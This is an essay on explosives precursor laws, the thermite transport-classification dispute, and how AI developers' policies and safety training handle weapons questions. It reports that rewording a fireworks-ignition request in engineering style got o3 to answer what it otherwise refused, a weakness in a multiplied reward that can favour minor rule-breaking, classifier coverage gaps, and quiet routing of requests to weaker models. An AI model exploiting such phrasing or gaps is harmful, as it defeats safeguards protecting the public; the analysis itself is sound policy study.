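For firearms, by contrast, the European Commission's counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026 included plans for a law that would make it a crime to illicitly create, possess or distribute blueprints for 3D-printed guns. In the same passage, the Commission says that extremists are sharing manuals for home-made explosives online, but its response is to review the precursors regulation, which suggests that for explosives it still prefers to control the chemicals. One likely reason, as with the American rule on gun files,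 is that a machine can use a gun file directly, while a bomb manual is little use without the chemicals.

### Britain's Poisons Act

Great Britain controls explosives precursors through the Poisons Act 1972. Amendments in 2015 extended the Act from poisons to precursors and created a single Home Office licence for both. A private person who has a restricted chemical above its limit without a licence can go to prison for up to two years. Sellers must report suspicious transactions, including those in aluminium and magnesium powders.

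The 2019 regulation began to apply after Britain had left the EU, so it did not bind Great Britain. But Britain changed its own rules in October 2023, which brought them close to the European ones. Sellers must now check the identity, trade and intended use of business customers, and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions. Reports are due within 24 hours. These rules still apply in 2026.

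The 2023 changes also moved some chemicals into the licensed tier, including one that campers burned in small stoves. The EU keeps that chemical in its reportable tier. Campers can switch to another fuel, so each loses little, but the two governments faced much the same threat and disagreed about whether the inconvenience was worth it.

Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland still applies the EU regulation under the Windsor Framework, the agreement on its trade after Brexit, according to *Consultation on control of explosive precursors* (2025), a notice on a Northern Irish business advice site. The Northern Ireland Office (2025) consulted on amending local regulations because they still did not fully implement rules that had applied there for four years.

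### The American study of 2018

The United States has no national system like the European one for controlling retail sales of explosives precursors. Congress told the Department of Homeland Security in 2007 to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. The department proposed rules in 2011 but never completed them.

The department later asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to keep precursors from bombers. Their 2018 study sorted 28 chemicals into three priority groups, based on whether bombers could use the chemical in a vehicle bomb or a smaller device, whether they had used it before, and how much it depended on other chemicals to be useful.

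The committee then compared four approaches to retail sales. The government could ban sales to private buyers, require a licence, record purchases in a registry, or add no new legal controls and support voluntary measures such as staff training. A ban would restrict private access to a chemical the most, but hobbyists and householders would lose it too. A registry would let them keep buying, but it would burden retailers and collect data on many innocent people.

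The committee recommended more support for voluntary measures and a much more detailed analysis of costs and benefits before any new mandate, without choosing one of the three mandatory approaches. It also asked officials to look at the sale of binary explosives as kits. Its caution was reasonable because it could describe who would bear each burden but had few measurements of how large the burdens were or how many attacks a rule would stop.

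### The American programme that lapsed

The main American precursor controls applied to facilities that held dangerous chemicals in bulk. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which covered more than 300 chemicals that terrorists might release, steal or sabotage. GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the program in its September 2026 report *Chemical Security*. Facilities with more than a set amount of a listed chemical reported it to the government, which identified the high-risk ones. By 2023 there were about 3,200 high-risk facilities, or 7 per cent of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

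The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme ended in July 2023 because its legal authority ran out. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that the House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate before the summer break. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, can no longer require facilities to report their chemicals, accept inspections or carry out their security plans, according to CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. The agency offers voluntary help instead.

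Congress had still not revived the programme when GAO reported three years later. CISA's voluntary help had also shrunk, because its active chemical security staff had fallen from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. Companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to call.

Officials and companies agreed that the most serious loss was the vetting of staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot search themselves. The programme had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but the department rejected this in August 2026, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

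The vetting had cost CISA about $500,000 a year for some eight years, or roughly $300,000 for each of the 13 matches. Whether it was worth the money depends on whether even one of those people was planning an attack. Nobody has published evidence either way, and being on a watchlist is not proof of a plot. The figure excludes what companies spent and any effect on people who never applied for a job because they expected a check.

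### Whether the rules prevent attacks

Researchers might have learned what such a programme achieves by comparing security before and after CFATS suddenly ended. As of June 2026, however, CISA had not assessed the effects of ending it. GAO asked for the old inspection data and concluded that they were no longer reliable enough to use.

The European Commission evaluated the EU's 2013 regulation before proposing its replacement. In the opening paragraphs of the 2019 regulation, lawmakers concluded that the earlier rules had helped to reduce the threat but had not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring precursors. The Paris, Brussels and Manchester attacks directly support only the second claim. The bombers obtained or made explosives despite the rules, whereas someone who gave up trying to buy precursors in a shop probably left no record.

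Article 21 of the new regulation required the Commission to report on a further evaluation by 2 February 2026. Europalov, a Norwegian service that follows EU legislation, records a call for evidence in the summer of 2024 and a public consultation from March to June 2025. The Commission was already considering whether to extend the rules to other high-risk chemicals that attackers might misuse. But the counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026 said only that a review was in progress, and in September the Commission's website still described the evaluation as under way.

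The evaluation will have better data than the previous one because member states now send the Commission yearly figures on suspicious transactions, thefts, licence applications, the most common reasons for refusing licences, and inspections. These figures can show whether sellers are taking part and how much the rules burden private buyers, but not easily whether attacks have become less likely. Reports of suspicious transactions could double because there are more plots or because shop staff are better trained.

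Attacks are too rare for a count of them to show whether the rules work. Suppose a country would expect five home-made bomb attacks in ten years without precursor rules, and two or three with them. If attacks occur independently of one another, then even without the rules the country would see two or fewer about one time in eight by chance. In a real country the effect would be even harder to detect, because policing, wars abroad and extremist movements all change over the same ten years.

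Bombers can also change their methods. On its 2025 consultation page, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, the European Commission asked how serious the threat from "alternative explosives precursors" was and how to control them. According to the counter-terrorism agenda, terrorists also attack with knives and vehicles. A rule that leads an attacker to use a knife instead of a bomb may still save lives, but it would not reduce the total number of terrorist attacks.

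The evidence therefore modestly supports precursor rules. They give sellers a reason to pay attention, give police leads, and make some chemicals harder to get. No one knows how many attacks they have stopped, so they don't prove that restricting access works, but the success of several bombers doesn't show that the rules are useless.

Substitution also matters for language models. A rule that covers a limited list of chemicals works partly because many people would not know what to use instead. Telling them would weaken the rule, even if nothing was sold. A model can explain to a camper why a fuel has disappeared from the shops and suggest another stove, but it should not help anyone find an unlisted chemical that would serve the same purpose in a bomb.

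## The dispute since 2016 over whether thermite is an explosive

European precursor rules cover the aluminium powder in thermite but not the iron oxide. Other rules apply once the two are mixed, and regulators have been arguing since 2016 about which ones. The dispute began over transport, because hauliers have to know what is in a drum before they load it.

Most countries base their rules for transporting dangerous goods on the Model Regulations, which a United Nations sub-committee of experts revises in two-year cycles. The regulations sort dangerous goods into nine classes. Class 1 covers explosives, and Division 4.1, part of Class 4, includes flammable solids such as matches. Goods that fit no class travel as ordinary freight. A product in Class 1 needs laboratory tests and official approval and faces restrictions on vehicles and aircraft, so its class can determine whether it is worth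 shipping.

The classes describe what might happen in an accident, such as a fire in the lorry, not how useful the goods would be to a criminal. Petrol is in Class 3 with paint and perfume, although arsonists often use it.

### The American answer

In 2016 several laboratories that test explosives for the American authorities asked PHMSA, the transport regulator, how to classify thermite. The agency set out its answer in *Explanation of Classification of Thermite Mixtures* (2023).

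US rules forbid shipping a new explosive until an approved laboratory has examined it and PHMSA has classified it. The agency checked its files and found relatively few applications to classify thermite. Given the size of the welding trade, a good deal of thermite had presumably been shipped as something other than an explosive.

PHMSA decided that all thermite mixtures meet the definition of an explosive. The main part of that definition covers products that work by "an extremely rapid release of gas and heat", or that can behave in a similar way. Welding thermite, whose reaction equation shows no gas being produced, fits this part poorly. But the definition also includes pyrotechnic substances. PHMSA counts thermite as one because its reaction sustains itself and it contains both fuel and oxidiser, whereas a flammable solid needs oxygen from outside.

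The other side's best argument is about purpose, which this reasoning barely covers. Under the UN scheme, as under European chemicals law, classification depends on the effect a substance was designed to produce. Heat is one of the effects that count, but track welders use thermite to get molten steel. The definition supports either reading, and nobody seems to have had welding in mind when writing it.

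PHMSA kept to its interpretation when companies wrote to ask about it. In one letter, it said no exemption allowed anyone to ship thermites, or articles containing them, without its approval. In a later letter, it described thermites as "provisionally considered explosives" and said that shipping them by air also required approval.

Meanwhile the agency paid for research, first at Southwest Research Institute from 2018 and then at a testing company, Safety Management Services. The researchers found that mixtures that count as thermite behave in widely different ways. They also doubted whether some of the standard UN tests suited these materials. Test N.1, for example, identifies solids that burn readily, but it was not designed for mixtures that carry their own oxygen.

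Safety Management Services agreed that all thermites meet the legal definition of an explosive, according to the *Thermite Research Report*, PHMSA's summary of the firm's work. But the firm also suggested tests that could free some thermites from the explosives rules. These conclusions are compatible because the definition is based on the kind of reaction a mixture has, while the tests assess how much damage it might do on the road.

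### Relief for powders but not for articles

Under the American definition, a pyrotechnic substance is an explosive unless the regulations class it as something else, and PHMSA has the power to do that.

Under the interim policy in the 2023 notice, a manufacturer must still send each thermite mixture to an approved laboratory before shipping it. If the mixture meets all the criteria of UN Test Series 2, which screens out substances too insensitive for Class 1, a senior PHMSA official may, but need not, class it as a flammable solid. The notice has no legal force. It describes how PHMSA had already handled some mixtures and encourages manufacturers of similar ones to apply.

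The arrangement is sensible, but it does not fit PHMSA's reasoning. PHMSA says thermite differs from a flammable solid because it needs no outside oxygen, yet it classifies some thermite as a flammable solid. At one point the notice refers to "Division 4.1 explosives", which mixes the two categories PHMSA is trying to separate. PHMSA is in effect using a milder class for mixtures that have no class of their own, and it describes the policy as a stopgap until the research is finished.

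A finished product that contains thermite, which the rules call an article, is still provisionally classed as an explosive even if PHMSA has already classed its filling as a flammable solid. Its maker must obtain a separate evaluation, and the product leaves Class 1 only if it meets the UN's exclusion criteria for articles.

PHMSA doesn't give a reason in the notice, but the obvious one is that tests on a sample of powder cannot show what a complete device would do to the people and cargo around it. The device may have other energetic parts. "Article" also covers everything from a small repair cartridge to a military munition, so a blanket exception based on the filling would have applied to all of them.

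Under the American policy, a powder may travel as a flammable solid while a device filled with it needs approval as an explosive. The European rule has the opposite effect, letting a powder leave the explosives class once it is sealed in a small enough device. Each rule makes sense by itself because it classifies the item being shipped, but a company can't infer the class of its product from the class of its powder.

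### The British safety notice

In a 2024 safety notice, *Manufacture, storage and carriage of thermites and thermite containing articles*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reported that companies were carrying thermites as flammable solids or as non-hazardous goods even though the thermites met the criteria for Class 1. HSE addressed the notice to hauliers, railways, shipping lines, airlines, the explosives industry, thermite suppliers and the offshore sector, which uses thermite tools in oil and gas wells.

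The document is marked March 2024, but DOSR's *Thermite Classification for Transport and Storage* (2024), in which the defence ministry's explosives safety regulator passed the warning on to the armed forces, gives 8 April as the date of issue. Northern Ireland's safety regulator published its own version, HSENI's *Manufacture, storage and carriage of thermites and thermite containing articles* (2024), on 3 April.

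In Britain, a substance's transport class also affects the rules for making and storing it. Under the Explosives Regulations 2014, a substance generally counts as an explosive if it would belong in Class 1 when packed for transport. A company that wrongly shipped its thermite as a flammable solid might therefore also have made and stored explosives without the necessary licences. The same link would explain why many of the older classroom demonstrations now require a certificate, even though they don't involve transporting thermite.

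HSE's notice covers only thermites that meet the Class 1 criteria, and it leaves open how many do. But one of the labels HSE found on misclassified goods, "flammable solid", is the one PHMSA offers as relief. Both regulators may be right about the particular products they examined. Still, an exporter sending the same drum to both countries could not tell from the word "thermite" on the label which classification applied.

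### A definition that nobody has written

British delegates raised the question at the UN sub-committee's session in Geneva in late 2024. They described several cases of thermite being shipped in the wrong class or as unregulated goods, and said that companies and national authorities both seemed confused. They offered to chair a correspondence group on the subject. The Dutch delegates supported more research but pointed out that a large amount of thermite was unregulated. These exchanges appear in a summary published by IHMM, an American institute that certifies managers of hazardous materials.

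The following May, the French industrial safety institute, Ineris, explained one source of the confusion in its slides *Problematique de la classification au transport des thermites* (2025). Thermite originally meant the mixture of aluminium and iron oxide. The name is now used for any combination of a metal and a metal oxide that react to give off heat, with or without other ingredients, and no regulation defines it.

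Ineris listed three groups of uses. The first, and by far the largest, is welding, especially of rails. The second is neutralising bombs, where a product may be on the border between producing heat and deflagrating. The third is specialised compositions made to generate gas or deflagrate. Welding charges go by the same name as these compositions but are meant to do neither.

One idea in the French slides was to take rail-welding mixtures out of the explosives class and deal with the rest separately. The rail trade is large, its products are well known, and it has shipped them for more than a century, so removing them would let officials spend their time on less familiar mixtures. But electricians also weld with thermite and have nearly as good a case for an exemption, so it is hard to decide where to stop. An exemption based on use would also depend on what the shipper declares, and the declared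 use doesn't affect how a mixture burns in a lorry.

### What the UN experts have agreed

The sub-committee returned to the subject in July 2025, at the first of its four sessions for 2025 and 2026. According to IHMM, it received a status report from the British-led group and a paper from SAAMI, an American association of firearms and ammunition makers, and referred both to its working group on explosives.

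The explosives experts agreed more than the earlier history would suggest. A British survey had found support for moving traditional railway thermites and similar industrial products out of Class 1, and the experts generally agreed with the move. They thought such products should usually go into another class or, where their properties allowed, travel without special rules. According to IHMM (2025), several regulators wanted a "hybrid approach" that would combine four kinds of evidence. The thermite dispute makes it fairly clear why none of the four is enough by itself.

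| Kind of evidence | What it contributes | Where it falls short for thermite |
|---|---|---|
| A definition | A shipper can tell at once which rules to read | It can put a rail-welding charge and a bomb filling in the same group |
| Intended use | It separates the welding charge from the bomb | It does not show how either would behave in a lorry fire |
| Experience | Decades of carrying a product safely count in its favour | A new mixture has no record |
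| Tested properties | They bear directly on the hazard | Some standard tests were not designed for a mixture with its own oxygen |

The experts also asked the full sub-committee for guidance on devices that deminers use, some of which contain thermite and pose only a low or medium hazard. They asked whether the devices' humanitarian purpose justified special treatment outside Class 1. That purpose does not change the hazard in a fire. But in a separate discussion that week about the definition of Class 1, the experts acknowledged that regulators already keep some products out of the class because they contain little explosive or because society benefits from them. All the national authorities agreed that it was important to regulate intentional explosives by definition.

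They had also heard, in another discussion, that some countries use the UN scheme for security and safe storage as well as for transport. An exception written in Geneva to help a rail contractor move a pallet may therefore also determine who needs a licence to keep one.

Progress since then has been slow. Ineris had hoped for an update to the UN rules by the end of 2026. The sub-committee held the third session of its cycle in the summer of 2026. MCF (2026), Sweden's civil defence agency, mentions in its account of the meeting that the sub-committee's explosives group delivered another report. By early December, neither the sub-committee nor the British-led group appears to have published a decision on thermites. If the current cycle ends without a decision, a change would normally have to wait for the next cycle, which runs to the end of 2028.

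A related American proposal would subdivide Class 9, which holds miscellaneous dangerous goods, and could eventually give some low-hazard products a place outside the explosives class. Americase International's *Executive Summary of the 68th Session of the UN Sub-Committee of Experts* reports that delegates could not agree on what criteria such products should meet, or whether their label should still carry the exploding-bomb symbol. They made no decision, and the Americans said they would bring a new version to the next session.

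### The Nehls amendment

In May 2026 Troy Nehls, a Republican congressman from Texas, tried to settle the American side of the dispute by statute. His *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R.* (Nehls, 2026) contains a clause for the BUILD America 250 Act, a large bill on roads, railways and public transport.

The clause defines thermite as a mixture mainly of powdered metal oxide and powdered metal fuel that produces molten metal and slag when ignited. It defines thermate as thermite with added ingredients that enhance the reaction. It then states that neither meets the UN definition of a pyrotechnic, which would have removed the step in PHMSA's argument that it uses to classify thermite as an explosive.

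Nehls also wanted to limit what the regulator could do next. Within 60 days of the law passing, any thermite or thermate that passed the preliminary screening in test N.1 would stop being a hazardous material, unless data showed that it posed an unreasonable risk in transport. The data would have to be public and peer-reviewed and include UN testing. Officials would also have to find that the risk arose from shipping a particular amount in a particular form, then publish their reasons and take public comments for 30 days. No one could be penalised for breaking a policy that was not publicly available at the time of shipment.

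The procedural half of this is easy to defend, because laboratories asked their question in 2016 and PHMSA did not publish a general explanation until 2023. That explanation described a practice PHMSA was already following, and it came in a non-binding notice. A manufacturer could fairly complain that the rules had been hard to know. The demand for published data also recalls *Tripoli*, in which judges rejected an explosives classification that ATF had not backed with measurements.

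The rest is much harder to defend. The clause would have made test N.1 the main criterion, after PHMSA's research had questioned whether that test suited mixtures that contain their own oxygen. A mixture that passed would not have moved to a milder class but would have stopped being hazardous material, so a fire crew arriving at a crash might have found no warning on the vehicle. At present a manufacturer has to show that a mixture is mild enough for relief, whereas Nehls would have required the government to show that it was dangerous.

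The definition is also problematic because it covers anything made mainly of the two powders that yields molten metal and slag. That includes welding charges and can include the filling of an incendiary grenade. Nehls probably had industrial users in mind, but the wording does not limit the definition to them. The definition might also exclude a mixture from the third French group, made to produce gas, even though its seller called it thermite.

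The committee does not seem to have adopted the amendment. AMPO's *Amendment Tracker* (2026), kept by an association of regional transport planners, lists it as filed with no action taken. This is not conclusive, because the tracker has the same entry for another Nehls amendment whose substance did get into the bill. But the package of agreed changes in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's official record (2026) has no thermite clause. *Rep. Troy E. Nehls Votes to Advance BUILD America 250 Act* (Office of Rep. Troy Nehls, 2026) does not mention thermite among the provisions he claimed credit for. The committee approved the bill on 21 May by 62 votes to 2, and there is no sign that Congress has taken up the thermite clause since.

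### One word for many materials

PHMSA and Nehls disagreed about nearly everything else, but both wanted to classify thermite in general first and deal with exceptions afterwards. PHMSA started by calling all thermite explosive and then had to exempt the milder mixtures, while Nehls started by calling none of it pyrotechnic and then had to find a way to include the dangerous ones. Either approach can work, but the exceptions end up deciding how most mixtures are classified, because the word "thermite" covers materials that differ so much in hazard.

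A rule for a language model based on the word "thermite" would have the same fault, with no laboratory to correct it. It would treat a freight clerk asking which class to put on a form like somebody asking how to fill a grenade. The clerk's question is about hazards and safety, and if the answer is wrong or missing, a drum could travel by lorry unmarked. A good reply would ask which country and product are involved, point out that powder and finished articles may be classified differently, and refer the clerk to the manufacturer's classification papers or the national regulator.

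The official class is also a poor guide to what a model should withhold. A model that withheld everything about Class 1 goods would refuse to discuss fireworks safety, and one that spoke freely about anything in a milder class would explain how to make petrol bombs. When PHMSA reclassifies a mixture from explosive to flammable solid, hauliers may handle it differently, but the change gives a model no new reason to disclose how to make it.

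## How language models have been told and trained to answer since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and competitors soon followed. These companies publish usage policies that set out what customers may do with a model, and they train the model to answer some requests and decline others. How a model treats thermite depends mostly on what its developer has decided about weapons and explosives in general.

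### Anthropic's rules on explosives

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reworded its rules on explosives at least twice since 2024. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from that June, barred customers from using the company's products to make, alter, design, sell or pass on weapons, explosives, dangerous materials and "other systems designed to cause harm" to people.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a revision of its usage policy that would apply from 15 September. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains the new rules on hacking, politics and law enforcement but does not mention explosives. Reporters found the change on explosives by comparing the old and new policies. According to *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, an article in The Verge, the new policy specifically prohibited developing high-yield explosives, along with biological, chemical, radiological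 and nuclear weapons. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, shows that in May 2026 the clause also covered precursors and the older general ban was still in place.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, prohibits customers from using Claude to design, produce, acquire, test or deploy "explosive or improvised explosive devices, or their precursors". It omits the term "high-yield". The general ban now covers systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force", whereas the older wording concerned harm to human life.

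Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and reports new patterns of misuse in weapons development. Calling the changes clarifications is mostly fair for explosives, since the general ban already named them. But the reference to destructive force extends the policy to devices meant to wreck equipment without hurting anyone, and militaries commonly use thermite for this purpose.

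| In force from | Wording on explosives | Effect on thermite |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | A general ban on weapons, explosives and dangerous materials | Covers a thermite bomb; unclear for welding thermite |
| September 2025 | The general ban, plus a specific one on high-yield explosives | The specific ban hardly fits thermite |
| November 2026 | A general ban that extends to destructive force, plus a specific one on explosive devices and precursors | Covers a thermite device meant only to destroy property; still unclear for welding thermite |

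### Which clause a thermite question meets

The "high-yield" clause was always a poor fit for thermite. Anthropic does not seem to have published a threshold for high yield, and energy alone would be a poor one. The textbook reaction releases about 4 kilojoules per gram, close to the 4.2 that engineers conventionally use for TNT, but thermite produces nothing like TNT's blast. Someone who asked Claude in early 2026 to help build a thermite bomb would have broken the general ban on weapons rather than this clause.

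The current specific clause fits a little better, because a prosecutor or a bomb-disposal officer might well call a thermite bomb an improvised explosive device. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not define that term or "precursors". Aluminium powder is an explosives precursor under European law, so on a very literal reading, an artist who asks Claude where to buy some is using Claude to acquire a precursor. Anthropic surely doesn't intend the clause to cover this. European lawmakers handled the same problem with two lists and a set of concentration limits, which would not fit in a usage policy of a few pages.

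Since 2024, it has been unclear whether the general ban covers welding thermite. If the phrase about destructive force applies to everything in the list, a company can use Claude to improve its rail-welding portions without breaking the ban. If the phrase applies only to the "other systems" at the end, "dangerous materials" has no qualifier and could include almost any hot or toxic industrial product.

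Other parts of the policy favour the narrower reading. Anthropic states that its prohibitions do not rule out any particular industry. It also sets conditions for customers who connect Claude to machines that control hazardous energy or mix hazardous chemicals without a person approving each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and the machine must enforce its own limits on variables such as temperature, regardless of the model's commands. These conditions would be unnecessary if Anthropic meant to ban all work with dangerous materials.

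Most questions about thermite fall outside these clauses, which prohibit activities such as developing, producing, designing and testing. A pupil who asks why aluminium takes oxygen from iron oxide is doing none of these.

### Education, public availability and severity

The weapons section has no exception for education or for information already public. Anthropic wrote exceptions into other parts of the policy for security research on a customer's own systems, journalism that touches on surveillance, and general educational content about law and medicine. The section also no longer includes the term "high-yield", which was its only explicit distinction of scale among explosives. So the policy gives little guidance on a historian's question about wartime incendiaries, which concerns a weapon but is educational and involves public information.

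Anthropic addresses such questions in a separate document, the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to consider, among other things, how severe a possible harm is, whether the information is freely available anyway, and the value of education. The constitution's absolute prohibition on helping with weapons covers those that could cause mass casualties, such as biological and nuclear weapons, so Claude has to use judgement when answering questions about thermite.

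OpenAI also separates rules for customers from rules for models. Its usage policies of October 2025 prohibited developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. The 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, addressed education more directly. Under these versions, a model should give facts and avoid actionable instructions on subjects with both good and harmful uses. OpenAI's example was nuclear fission, which a model should explain without giving more help toward building a weapon than an online encyclopedia easily would. This makes public availability a rough limit on detail, but an encyclopedia allows much less detail than "anything ever printed" would. Goldschmidt's patents, for example, are public, but few readers would come across their contents in an encyclopedia article.

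The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI came closest to a general exception. Google reserved the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A teacher would find this more welcoming than Anthropic's weapons section, but Google decides whether to grant an exception.

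### The fireworks question

Usage policies are written for customers, but a model learns how to reply from training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models and why it changed the method for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Under the older method, the model classified each request as safe or unsafe, then answered fully or refused outright. Around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, models refused requests that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or looked too much like ones that did. Later models such as o3 could reason about the written rules before replying, but they still had to choose between answering and refusing.

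The main example of what goes wrong is a question about setting off fireworks. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two versions, both asking for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic composition electrically. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full, with calculated values and a list of components. The other used plainer language and opened by asking how to do the job from a distance, and o3 refused it in a single sentence. Someone who meant harm could therefore have got the information by writing like an engineer, and a hobbyist who wrote casually would have been refused.

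When given the engineering version, GPT-5 declined to provide specifications and explained why. It then advised a user planning a permitted display to follow the relevant fire-safety standards, work under a licensed pyrotechnician, get technical data from the manufacturer and use a certified firing system. It also offered to draw up a checklist of questions for suppliers and a calculation template with symbols in place of numbers.

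Of the five levels of detail, o3 answered at the level of a device. GPT-5's reply instead covered hazards and safety, and the use of a finished commercial product, while the template added some principle. A real display operator loses little, because the manufacturer's data is more reliable than a model's estimate. The same approach would suit a track welder who asks how to start a thermite weld, since the kit's maker supplies both the igniter and the instructions.

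Yuan and colleagues do not show GPT-5's reply to the plainer version, so the example doesn't establish that the new model treats the two versions alike. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, introduces the question as one about the minimum energy needed to ignite a display, which is far less specific than the request GPT-5 declined. The question as introduced sounds like school physics, and a model that refused to discuss it would be over-cautious.

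### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI calls the new method safe completion. Training starts with worked examples, which a reasoning model writes after receiving a request with the relevant safety rules and reasoning through them. Another model discards replies that break the rules. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples with the rules removed from the requests, so that the model has to learn the rules itself. The examples teach it to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

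In the next stage the model writes its own replies, and two other models score each one from 0 to 1. The safety score *s* is 1 for a reply that fully follows the rules and 0 for a serious or definite violation. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's wider interests through useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product of the two:

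r = h × s

The scores below are invented, but they show what the formula encourages.

| Reply to the fireworks question | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer, clearly against the rules | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Specifics withheld, with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Fuller answer that breaks the rules slightly | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

If OpenAI had added the scores, the full technical answer would have earned 1.0 and the flat refusal 1.1, so training would have done little to favor one over the other. Because OpenAI multiplied them, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation, and a flat refusal is a poor choice whenever the model can offer something useful.

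The last row of the table shows a weakness. Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be helpful while strictly following the safety rules, but when the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small violation. The outcome depends on how heavily the safety scorer penalizes borderline replies. If it treated one detail of a thermite formulation as a minor lapse, the training could teach the model to include that detail.

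OpenAI also rewrote the scorer's rules, which now test whether the reply gives "meaningful facilitation" rather than whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. Meaningful facilitation is help that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, including step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting and suggesting ideas. This is close to the idea of uplift. The inclusion of troubleshooting matters for old patents and bomb manuals, whose instructions often fail until somebody corrects them. A model may still give general information, such as an outline of car thieves' common methods, without explaining how to carry one out.

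The user's purpose still matters at the extremes. If someone writes that they want to blow up a building, the model should decline even general information it would give anyone else. The American offence of instructing a person known to be planning a crime works similarly. But a claim of historical interest is not enough to justify an answer. In their tests, Yuan and colleagues class a request for a historical account of a bomb recipe as dual-use, because the recipe would work just as well for a bomber.

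### GPT-5 compared with o3

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. These models differ in many ways, so the researchers also built a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training.

An automated grader rated GPT-5 safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. OpenAI also hired people to compare replies to 2,000 requests about illegal behaviour. The reviewers did not know which model had written each reply, and they judged safety by their own standards because they did not see OpenAI's rules.

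| Human reviewers' judgement | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Small model, refusal training | Small model, safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 85% | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 32% | 56% | 30% | 53% |

The matched pair is the better guide to the effect of the training itself. In that pair, the safe-completion model was much more helpful and slightly safer. However, the automated grader rated it slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, which would include a request for a thermite bomb. Yuan and colleagues say these extra failures were probably less severe.

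The evidence on severity is fairly strong. In a separate test with 620 requests related to biological weapons, 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. A model trained to give partial answers apparently reveals less when its replies are unsafe.

On malicious requests, safe completion raised the matched model's helpfulness score by more than a point on a four-point scale. But the scale gives 1 to a flat refusal, 2 to a reply that only educates the user about safety, and 3 to one that offers good alternatives, so a model can gain a point by adding unrequested safety advice to a refusal. The human reviewers' preference is better evidence that people found the replies useful, though presumably few of the reviewers were pyrotechnicians. Yuan and colleagues do not give separate results for explosives.

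Other developers were moving in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had already reported in February 2025 that, when training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it preferred replies that both followed its policy and were more helpful.

Some newer models instead pass risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic did this with certain requests when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company changed its approach after critics objected that it was doing this quietly. The objection would apply to thermite too, because a rail inspector who unknowingly got a weaker model's answer might rely on a mistake in it, but would look elsewhere after an open refusal.

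### Classifiers that screen conversations

Developers run filters, called classifiers, alongside a model. Many classifiers are language models themselves. A classifier can block a reply, and it can also flag a conversation for staff to review later.

Under Anthropic's policy, real-time safeguards may block or limit replies, though a block does not by itself mean that the user has broken the rules. The policy doesn't list every subject these safeguards cover. Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards in "select domains" and gives two example programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, neither of which concerns explosives. Anthropic may well screen for explosives in real time without saying so, but it has no obvious public commitment to do so.

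Even the classifiers for the most serious subjects have had gaps in coverage. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic had not run its bioweapon classifiers on about 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this itself and downgraded its February verdict. The gap came from where the company ran the classifiers, so a better classifier would not have closed it.

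One newer method does appear to cover explosives, because it covers anything that may break the usage policy. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation immediately after replying. Claude records whether the request may have been harmful, the kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

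On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94 per cent of those it labelled high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Because these figures are measured against the classifier's labels, they don't show how much misuse both methods miss.

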